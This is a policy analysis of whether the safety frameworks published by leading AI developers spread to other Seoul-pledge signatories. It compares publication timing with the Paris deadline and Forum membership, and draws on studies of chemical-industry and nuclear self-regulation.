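# Whether frontier AI safety practices spread from leading developers to the rest of the industry

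## The safety practices, the developers and what counts as adoption

Frontier AI safety practices are the procedures that companies building the most capable AI models use to look for severe risks in them, such as serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to try to keep those risks within limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set an example for other developers between September 2023 and May 2024, when each published a policy on when a model would count as dangerous and what the company would then do. Other developers have since published their own policies, encouraged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and by the governments that collected safety pledges around a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

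Those three companies are the leading developers, and everyone else who builds large general-purpose models is a second-tier developer. The labels reflect who published first, not size, so Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are all second-tier. The question is whether the leaders' practices reached the second tier by diffusion, meaning that later companies adopted them because the first ones had them. Similar practices alone don't show diffusion, since a government may have asked every company for the same document. A matching document also doesn't show that a company changed how it tests or releases its models.

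### The safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve examples. The names vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but nearly all the frameworks are built around if-then promises.

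The second version of OpenAI's framework, for example, sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical threats. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which OpenAI's obligations change. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI tests its models to see whether they have reached this threshold. If one has, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it must also have appropriate security for the model during development. A higher threshold, Critical, covers among other things a model that could help an expert devise a highly dangerous new agent. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

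The threshold, evaluation, safeguard and halt each lose most of their effect if any of the others is missing. A threshold triggers nothing unless developers test whether a model has reached it, and test results commit nobody to act if no threshold has been set.

Safeguards come in two main forms. Deployment measures stop users from drawing on a dangerous ability. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the developer's protections. A pause commitment is a promise either to withhold a release or to stop development, which is a bigger step. Meta's framework provides for stopping development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. METR also looks for a testing schedule, some form of oversight, a procedure for revising the policy, and elicitation, which means trying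 to draw out everything a model can do before concluding that it cannot do something. Some of these elements appear in all twelve documents, but elicitation appears in only seven.

### Evaluations and system cards

The arrangement depends on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or could act dangerously by itself. These tests vary widely in cost and in what they can show. The cheapest are fixed question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, with photographs and micrographs, on troubleshooting practical work with viruses. A research fund that the Frontier Model Forum supports helped pay for it, and safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can now use it, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The most expensive tests are uplift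 studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), lists several methods between these two: expert-led exercises, tests of models acting as autonomous agents, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

The work a second-tier developer takes on when it adopts regular evaluations therefore depends on which ones it runs. Running someone else's question set takes relatively little work. METR describes a fuller programme for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that combined uplift trials with novices, tests of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public biology benchmark. Scores can also become less informative over time. Meserole told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that many public cyber benchmarks were close to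 saturation, with so many models scoring so high that the results are no longer a good measure of improvement.

Outsiders learn of such results mostly through the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. For example, Meserole cited Anthropic's own system card when he told the subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in the cyber benchmark CyBench.

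A card with little detail is weaker evidence of limited testing than it might seem, at least in biology, where a detailed account of what a model can do may help someone misuse it. In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting biological test results into three tiers, one for the public, one for trusted expert networks and one for the developer alone. A company that follows this advice will publish less than it knows, so its card may look like that of a company that did little testing.

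### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, lists its tasks as identifying best practices, supporting safety research and helping companies and governments share information. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the members were these same six companies, and as of September 2026 the news list in the Forum's *Publications* showed no new members.

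The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation funded by its members' fees. Its annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Its board consists of one executive from each member company. It has the US tax status of a business association and does not lobby, according to its *Our mission* page.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company applying to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models and disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating them. It must also have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a deployment, support third-party evaluations and other safety research, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. The criteria mention no audit after admission and no penalty for members that stop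 meeting them.

The Forum has loosened its definition of "frontier". In 2023 its founders reserved the word for models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, excludes every model already on the market. For membership, the Forum now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all others widely deployed for at least twelve months. It says it chose the broader wording to bring in more participants. A company several months behind the leaders could therefore qualify, but xAI, Mistral AI, Cohere and Nvidia are still not members.

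Publication dates suggest that the Forum played a smaller role in spreading frameworks than it claims. In its annual report it claims a key role in pioneering them, but all three leading developers had published theirs before the Forum issued its first brief on what a framework should contain, in November 2024. A brief on thresholds followed on 7 February 2025, days before the Seoul pledge's deadline. By March 2025 METR could already count twelve published frameworks. The Forum's longer technical reports, on capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments, came out between April and August, so they could have influenced revisions but are unlikely to have influenced first drafts. Members may well have discussed the ideas privately beforehand, but outsiders cannot check this.

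### What the Seoul signatories promised

The other promoters were the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea. On 21 May 2024 they announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These were all six Forum members and Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025.

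Each signatory's central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four in effect specify what the framework should contain. Signatories will assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They will also set out how they intend to keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

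In the remaining paragraphs, on follow-through, companies promise to keep improving their methods, assign people and resources to the work, be open with the public about how they carry it out, and explain what part outsiders play, if any. A separate list of best practices includes red-teaming, protecting unreleased weights, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do, which is roughly what a system card contains.

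The commitments leave companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, though with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government. It may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It may also change its approach later if it discloses the change and explains why. No one is assigned to check compliance. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a company with less advanced models can sign in good faith without having any model that is covered.

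### Leading developers and Forum members

Some developers outside the Forum published safety frameworks before some of its members did, so membership does not separate the leaders on safety from the followers. Going by the order of METR's list, Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and Naver, the South Korean internet company, published theirs before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Neither Magic nor Naver belongs to the Forum, while Microsoft was a founding member. The Forum also admitted Amazon and Meta before either had a framework. To join in May 2024, they had to show that they were deploying frontier models or building toward them, and that they had a record of putting safety mitigations into their development process.

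The three leading developers have recently been organising separately from the other Forum members. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body, which The Straits Times, in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), described as a joint project with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the plan is modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and includes standards for testing models before release. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are not among the planners. Comparing Forum members with non-members therefore tests for differences by membership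 and gives little evidence of whether anyone copied the leaders.

### Nominal and substantive adoption

A company adopts a practice nominally when it copies its form, typically by publishing a document, without changing its testing, safeguards or release decisions. Adoption is substantive when the practice changes what the company tests, what it discloses, or whether and how it releases a model. Outsiders cannot watch companies make these decisions, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, some of it much stronger than the rest.

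The weakest sign of adoption is that a document exists, and even that can be disputed. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists both separately from the published frameworks.

It matters more whether the terms are specific enough for someone to notice a breach. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, says in its opening list that its biological threshold applies when a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which is broad enough to cover what a good textbook could do. Further on, G42 is more specific and describes a person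 with only introductory biology experience developing a weapon. Mentioning quantitative thresholds doesn't guarantee a firm commitment either, since xAI says only that it "may utilize" them.

Another measure of adoption is whether the company reports the tests it promised. A useful report names the model, the danger and the risk level reached. OpenAI, for example, reported that its o1-preview and o1-mini models had reached its medium risk level because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats.

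The strongest sign of adoption is a release decision that follows from a test result, such as a delay, a restricted launch or an extra safeguard that the developer ties to a threshold. It is also the easiest sign to miss, because a company whose models are far below its thresholds will have no such decision to show, even if its policy is sincere, and a company that delays a model may never mention it. A developer might also test carefully and publish nothing. But companies generally have more reason to advertise good practice than to hide it, so a long silence about promised tests should count against a developer.

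### Other reasons why companies might behave alike

Suppose a second-tier developer shows all of these signs. It might still not have learned anything from the leading three.

Diffusion in the strict sense requires imitation, meaning that people at the later company read the earlier policies and borrowed from them. The best evidence would be shared details that neither company had to adopt. Google DeepMind's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon's uses "Critical Capability Thresholds", which looks like borrowing, although both companies have seats on the Forum's board and the phrase could have spread through its meetings.

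If the same few specialists advise several companies, their advice will make the companies' frontier safety policies similar, even if no company copied another. METR proposed such policies before any developer had one, and since August 2024 it has published side-by-side comparisons that anyone drafting a framework could use as a template.

If government pressure leads developers to adopt safety practices, adoption should cluster around political dates. The clearest example is the Seoul pledge, with its Paris deadline, and governments have since sought more commitments. In September 2026, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed a French call that includes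 a promise of shutdown mechanisms, which a French safety group thought too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. California now requires large frontier developers by law to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar contents. A framework published under those rules is therefore weak evidence that its developer chose to follow Anthropic's example.

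Finally, the companies may simply be responding to the same risks. All of them have seen their models get better at biology and hacking, and testing for danger is a natural reaction. If so, the developers with the strongest models should act first. Diffusion from the leaders predicts nearly the same order, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Magic is a partial exception because it committed to a framework before it had the tests that would have revealed a danger. In its policy, it promised to develop detailed evaluations before deploying frontier coding models.

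These causes also overlap. The thresholds, safeguards and halts in the Seoul text closely resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI had already published, so a company that wrote its framework only to honour the pledge may have indirectly copied the leaders.

To say that the leading developers caused Microsoft to adopt a framework is to say that Microsoft would otherwise have had none, or a later or weaker one. Nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done if Anthropic had not published its policy. Before its framework appeared, Microsoft had also helped to found the Forum, signed at Seoul, had access to the same published advice as everyone else and was building powerful models, and any of these could have influenced its decision. Magic is a clearer case because it belonged neither to the Forum nor to the original sixteen signatories, which leaves imitation and expert advice as the likelier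 influences, but a single start-up is limited evidence.

Comparing Forum members with non-members does not resolve the difficulty. The Forum looks for a safety record before admitting a company, so its members may already have been more careful than other companies. Such a selection effect would produce a gap between the two groups even if joining the Forum had no effect on a company's practices.

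## What studies of other industries predict about late adopters

Researchers have tracked companies in other industries for years after they signed voluntary codes. In the chemical industry, a well-measured case, companies that signed up improved no faster than those that didn't. This suggests that a published framework is not enough to show that a second-tier AI developer has improved its safety practices.

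### Why organisations come to look alike

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and written programmes) from its daily work. They argued that organisations often adopt formal structure because other people expect it and an organisation without it looks negligent, whereas the usual explanation was that it coordinates the work. Their examples include a No Smoking sign, which helps protect a company from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it, and an economic analysis that reassures investors even if nobody has read it.

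General rules often fit particular work badly. Following one exactly may be expensive or pointless, but an organisation that openly dropped it would lose its good standing. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in this position to keep the formal structure but let the actual work differ from it, which they called decoupling. Managers leave goals vague, stop collecting data on results and inspect as little as possible, since an inspection would expose the gap between the structure and the work. Outsiders often go along with this, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept credentials at face value. If the theory is right, companies in the same industry should have similar documents but quite different practices.

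Decoupling is not always deceitful. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly commit to a policy often also work informally to make things turn out well, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse. They also expected less decoupling where outsiders can judge the product, as when customers and governments inspect cars in a way they can't inspect high school graduates. Customers soon find out whether an AI model writes good code, but they can't tell how hard its developer looked for signs that it could help with a weapon. Decoupling should therefore be easier in safety testing than in most of what an AI company does.

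A second theory explains why organisations become alike. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) describes three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends, mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate one another, and normative pressure comes from professionals who carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. In AI, these correspond to political pledges, copying from the leading developers, and the advice of a small group of safety specialists. DiMaggio and Powell thought that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force behind such changes. On that view, similar safety frameworks could spread without a commercial reason, whether or not they work.

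### Early and late adopters

Both articles proposed hypotheses but did not test them. One way to test them is to compare early adopters of a practice with late ones. If a practice spreads because it solves a problem, organisations with that problem should adopt it. Once everyone expects the practice, organisations without the problem will adopt it too.

American cities seem to have followed this pattern when they adopted civil service procedures, the formal rules for hiring and managing city staff, between 1880 and 1935. Cities that adopted them before 1915 appear to have been trying to fix specific administrative problems. Later, people had come to expect a proper city government to have these procedures, and cities adopted them more for that reason. This is evidence only about motive, since a city that adopted the rules to look respectable could still have applied them strictly.

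*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) uses survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals to examine how they adopted total quality management, a method by which staff measure and continually improve their own work. Early adopters tailored the method to their own needs in order to become more efficient. Later adopters took over the version that had become normal among hospitals and gained legitimacy from doing so.

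This suggests checking whether an AI developer that adopts a safety framework late has tailored it to its own models. A developer that has worked out which dangers its models could pose, and which tests would reveal them, should produce a document that departs from the template in places. Close conformity is not strong evidence of a problem, though, because copying a good template is also a sensible way to save time. The late hospitals may also have had less to gain from the method than the early ones.

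In one respect, AI developers have less reason than hospitals to do the costly part. A hospital that becomes more efficient keeps much of the benefit, whereas a safety framework mostly protects people outside the company, and the company pays for the tests and any delay.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The closest parallel to the Seoul Commitments is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association started in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the public made little distinction between companies. The association therefore required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices.

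*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes an industry association whose codes left nearly everything to its member companies. The codes required members to work on reducing waste, for example, but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

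King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions about Responsible Care. It might work without penalties, because members would embarrass laggards in meetings, absorb new values and learn useful methods from one another. Or companies might join for the reputation and then relax their efforts, since the public would find it harder to tell clean members from dirty ones.

To find out which happened, they used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of factory emissions, for 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions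 were above or below that level. A company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. So were larger companies, better-known ones and those that concentrated on chemicals, all of which had more to lose from the industry's bad name. The Frontier Model Forum asks applicants for a safety record, so its selection effect should run the other way, toward safer companies. A group that doesn't inspect members after admitting them could attract both safer and less safe companies.

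Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in yearly improvement was 0.045 on King and Lenox's scale, about a ninth of a standard deviation, and was statistically significant. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant, but that test relied on little data because it depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care did harm, but more confident that it hadn't made its members improve faster than other companies.

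There are other reasons for caution. The main models explained only about 5% to 7% of the variation in improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The codes also covered more than toxic emissions, and members may have done better on worker accidents or on checking their suppliers.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry did fall by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, a simple comparison of members with non-members would miss the programme's main benefit. But the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox later attributed the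 industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, neither of which requires Responsible Care.

Before these numbers existed, Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, called Responsible Care far-reaching and sophisticated but found that it had collective action problems, and argued for regulating the industry differently. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three such problems. Poor performers join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members do less than they promised because nobody can see (moral hazard), and companies leave the expense to others while sharing the improved reputation (free riding).

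By 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, as it pointed out in a reply to Lenox in the Duke Chronicle. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their results don't cover these changes.

### Nuclear peer review and the value of inspection

Self-regulation seems to have worked much better in American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include staff from other operators to examine its members' plants. In a 1994 book about INPO, Joseph Rees concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

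King and Lenox treat INPO as the main counterexample to their own result and point to several ways it differed from Responsible Care. It involved fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent heavily on safety had less reason to fear losing business to one that didn't. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, which the commission could then inspect for itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

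The Seoul Commitments have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's INPO inspectors or the regulator behind them. An AI version of INPO would need engineers from rival companies to examine a developer's unreleased models and judge its testing against a common standard. It would also need an agency that could stop a release if the developer ignored the engineers' findings. The Seoul signatories also compete hard with one another, which makes a costly delay harder to accept.

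The evidence that INPO made nuclear plants safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. Researchers can't isolate the effect of its peer reviews, because every US nuclear operator is a member and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was regulating the same plants throughout.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions from well-informed outsiders. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) suggests that monitoring and threats of sanctions have different effects. Short and Toffel studied US industrial facilities that were covered by the Clean Air Act and had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance history were significantly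 less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

An earlier paper by the same researchers looked at pollution itself, and Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) quotes its results. Among facilities that joined a self-policing programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less frequent on average, and regulators reduced their scrutiny. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of either among those with poor records. Regulators seem to have rightly distrusted promises from repeat offenders.

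Voluntary codes may not improve the worst performers, even though those companies in principle have the most to learn, because they haven't yet made the easy improvements. A small study of 16 facilities by Nash and Howard, which King and Lenox cite, also found that Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had some kind of environmental programme. A company may need people who understand the advice to make much use of it. In AI, a developer with no biosecurity staff would struggle to run the tests in someone else's framework, even if it wanted to.

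### Where the comparison with AI is weak

All this evidence comes from industries that were easier to study than AI. King and Lenox had emissions reports from before Responsible Care began, and they remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers have no common measure of harm to report. The harms that frameworks address are severe and, so far, rare, and it is hard to tell from rare events which companies are careful. King and Lenox left accidents out of their analysis for that reason.

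There are also only 20 Seoul signatories, so an average could reverse if two or three of them changed their minds, and no statistical method will fix that.

Timing is also less informative than in the older cases. Civil service rules spread among cities over about half a century, whereas only 17 months separated Anthropic's first framework from the Seoul deadline. A developer that published near the end of that period may have been waiting to see whether others would, or it may have been short of staff. Late adopters in AI also tend to have less capable models, which can be a good reason to run fewer tests. Hospitals that adopted quality management late had no similar reason to do less, because they still had patients to treat.

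### Four predictions

The older studies can't supply a failure rate for AI, but they do suggest what to look for.

1. Late adopters will copy the visible form of a framework, such as its headings, risk categories and vocabulary, more faithfully than the parts that cost money or delay a release. Late frameworks tailored to the company's own models would count against this, especially if its system cards then reported the promised tests in detail.

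2. Joining the Forum or signing at Seoul will not by itself do much to change how a company tests and releases its models. A gap between members and non-members won't settle the matter, so it is more useful to compare a company's conduct before and after it joined.

3. Companies will keep the promises that outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether a framework appeared by the deadline, but few people can see whether the tests behind it were thorough, so the first promise should be kept far more often. Testing should improve where someone with enough access and expertise is looking, whether that is a regulator, an independent evaluator or a journalist.

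4. Developers with a poor record on earlier safety promises will be the least likely to keep new ones. If that is right, voluntary frameworks will mostly improve developers that were already fairly careful. A developer that had neglected testing and then changed course after signing, with no regulator pressing it, would be good evidence against this.

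## Pledges signed and frameworks published

Studies of other industries suggest that companies would be more likely to publish a safety framework on time than to keep their other Seoul promises. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had done so, but only six of the other 14 had.

Seven of the nine second-tier frameworks appeared within weeks of the deadline governments had set, and no other signatory published one in the rest of 2025. The timing therefore seems to have depended more on the deadline than on the leaders' example.

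### The 20 signatories

The frameworks were due by 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, published the day after the signing, explained that developers that already had a framework did not need to write another. The three leading developers had therefore already met the central promise when they signed. The four late signatories, Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, joined three days before the deadline, according to MLex (2025).

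The table is in order of first publication. The last column gives the position in December 2025, unless the entry has a later date.

| Signatory | Forum member | Joined the pledge | First framework | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | May 2024 | September 2023 | 3.4 (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | Yes | May 2024 | December 2023 | 2 |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | Yes | May 2024 | May 2024 | 3.0 |
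| Magic | No | February 2025 | Mid-2024 | Original |
| Naver | No | May 2024 | Mid-2024 | Original |
| Meta | Yes | May 2024 | February 2025 | Fuller text (by July 2026) |
| G42 | No | May 2024 | February 2025 | Original |
| Cohere | No | May 2024 | February 2025 | Original |
| Microsoft | Yes | May 2024 | February 2025 | Original |
| Amazon | Yes | May 2024 | February 2025 | Original |
| xAI | No | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft) | Finished version |
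| Nvidia | No | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Original |
| IBM | No | May 2024 | None; summary of existing governance | – |
| Samsung Electronics | No | May 2024 | None; framework for on-device AI | – |
| Inflection AI | No | May 2024 | None | – |
| Mistral AI | No | May 2024 | None | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | May 2024 | None | – |
| Zhipu AI | No | May 2024 | None | – |
| 01.AI | No | February 2025 | None | – |
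| MiniMax | No | February 2025 | None | – |

All twelve frameworks provide for later updates, but by December 2025 METR's index showed updates to only four. Three belonged to the leading developers and the fourth to xAI, whose first version was a draft it still had to finish. No second-tier developer had revised a completed framework. For most of them this is weak evidence of neglect, because their frameworks were only about ten months old, but Magic and Naver had not revised theirs in more than a year.

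Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and November 2026, five of them in 2026, according to METR. Frequent revision suggests that someone at the company is working with the policy, but it doesn't mean the policy is getting stricter. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades developers, recommends that Anthropic reverse a change it made in version 3.0.

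The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. That makes Meta the first second-tier developer known to have replaced a finished framework with a fuller one, though by then it had a legal reason to do so.

### Forum members and the rest

Forum membership at first appears decisive in whether a signatory published a framework. All six Forum members among the 20 signatories did, and six signatories picked at random would all be publishers only about one time in 42.

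But half of the Forum's members are the leading developers, who published their frameworks before the Seoul pledge and so can't have been prompted by it. Excluding them leaves 17 second-tier signatories, nine of which published frameworks. All three Forum members in this group (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) published, compared with six of the 14 non-members. If three companies were picked at random from the 17, all three would have published about one time in eight, so the difference could be due to chance.

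A signatory's home country predicts whether it published a framework nearly as well as Forum membership does. All the Forum's members are American. Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, including three of the five outside the Forum. Only three of the nine signatories from elsewhere did so: Cohere of Canada, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Naver of South Korea. These numbers are too small to separate the effect of joining the Forum from the effects of a company's size, its home government and the strength of its models.

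The count also depends on what qualifies as a framework. IBM and Samsung responded to the Seoul pledge with their own documents, and including those would raise the non-members' total from six of 14 to eight. METR counts Cohere's framework but notes that it focuses on risks to the business customers who use Cohere's models. Limiting the count to frameworks about catastrophes might exclude it, which would lower the total to five. Reasonable people could disagree about these choices, so the non-members' publication rate is somewhere between 36% and 57%.

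The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test than counting published frameworks. It tracked the original sixteen signatories and announced nine days after the deadline that most of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not delivered everything they had promised. Meta had published a framework by then, so a company can publish one and still fail this test. A simple count also gives the same weight to a framework that nobody at the company consults as to one that has delayed a release.

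### Six signatories without a framework

In December 2025, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI still had no published framework, according to METR. There is no clear sign that any of them has published one since. The Future of Life Institute credited five companies with new or fuller frameworks in July 2026, and none of the six was among them. That is weak evidence, because the institute was describing a trend among large developers, not checking whether companies had kept their Seoul pledges. A developer could also write a framework for a regulator and keep it private.

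Joining late partly excuses some of the companies without a framework. 01.AI and MiniMax joined three days before the deadline, too late to write a serious safety policy in time. But they still had none ten months later, whereas Nvidia joined at the same time and had a framework by March. The other four companies without one had almost nine months' notice.

A minimal framework would have required few resources. Magic had shown that a small company could produce a framework, and by December 2025 METR was offering example drafts, including one for developers whose models were not yet at the frontier, and inviting companies to ask for help.

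A better excuse is that some of these companies may have had no model advanced enough for the pledge to cover. Such a company could still have published a short framework saying so and stating at what point it would start testing. If it had no intention of building such models, its only apparent reason to sign was that signing was easy and put its name next to Google's and OpenAI's.

Three of the six are Chinese, and Chinese developers have safety commitments of their own. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a domestic pledge that 17 companies signed in December 2024.

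Mistral's failure to publish a framework is harder to explain. The company is French and the frameworks were due by a summit that France hosted, so its failure was more awkward for the hosts than any other company's. Either the French government did not press Mistral to publish or the pressure had no effect.

### Publication around the Paris deadline

Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025. Magic, Naver and the three leading developers published theirs before 2025, and about half a year passed before another company did. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, and Nvidia had followed by March. METR's comparison, updated in December 2025, listed no other companies.

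Seven of the nine second-tier frameworks came out in February and March 2025. If they had been spread evenly between the Seoul summit and the end of 2025, about one would have come out every two months.

All twelve companies on METR's list of published frameworks are Seoul signatories, and Magic is the only second-tier developer among them that published before it signed. If companies had been imitating the leaders without a deadline, their frameworks should have come out gradually, because they would have read the leaders' policies at different times and taken different amounts of time to decide. Some frameworks should also have come from companies that had signed nothing.

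A July 2025 framework by the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, comes closest to being another exception. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an example for other developers to adopt. The lack of frameworks from non-signatories is weaker evidence against the spread of safety practices than it seems, because most of the large Western developers were already on the Seoul list, leaving few others to imitate them.

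None of the eight companies that missed the February deadline, counting IBM and Samsung, published a framework in 2025. A company that had simply run out of time should have published in the spring or summer. The companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline, so they had little reason to hurry, and apparently little reason to publish at all.

Perhaps Amazon, Microsoft and the others would have published at some point in 2025 anyway, in which case the February deadline moved publication forward by a few months without much changing the number of publishers. Publication dates can't settle whether the deadline affected more than timing, because a burst of publications followed by none would fit either explanation. They do show that few second-tier developers followed the leaders before a government set a deadline.

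Forum membership made no visible difference to the timing. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the three second-tier members, published their frameworks in the same month as G42, Cohere and xAI, which are not members. Meetings with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may still have made the three members keener to have a framework.

Companies could still have copied the leaders' wording. They knew from Seoul when to publish and roughly which topics to cover, but they still had to write the documents, and the leaders' frameworks were an obvious source.

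### New pledges in late 2026

Three more sets of pledges came out between September and December 2026. They give a second chance to see who signs and what signatories agree to let others check.

The first came from the White House. Six companies signed it on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *AISN #83*, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Two members of the Forum, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign, and Nvidia and xAI are not members.

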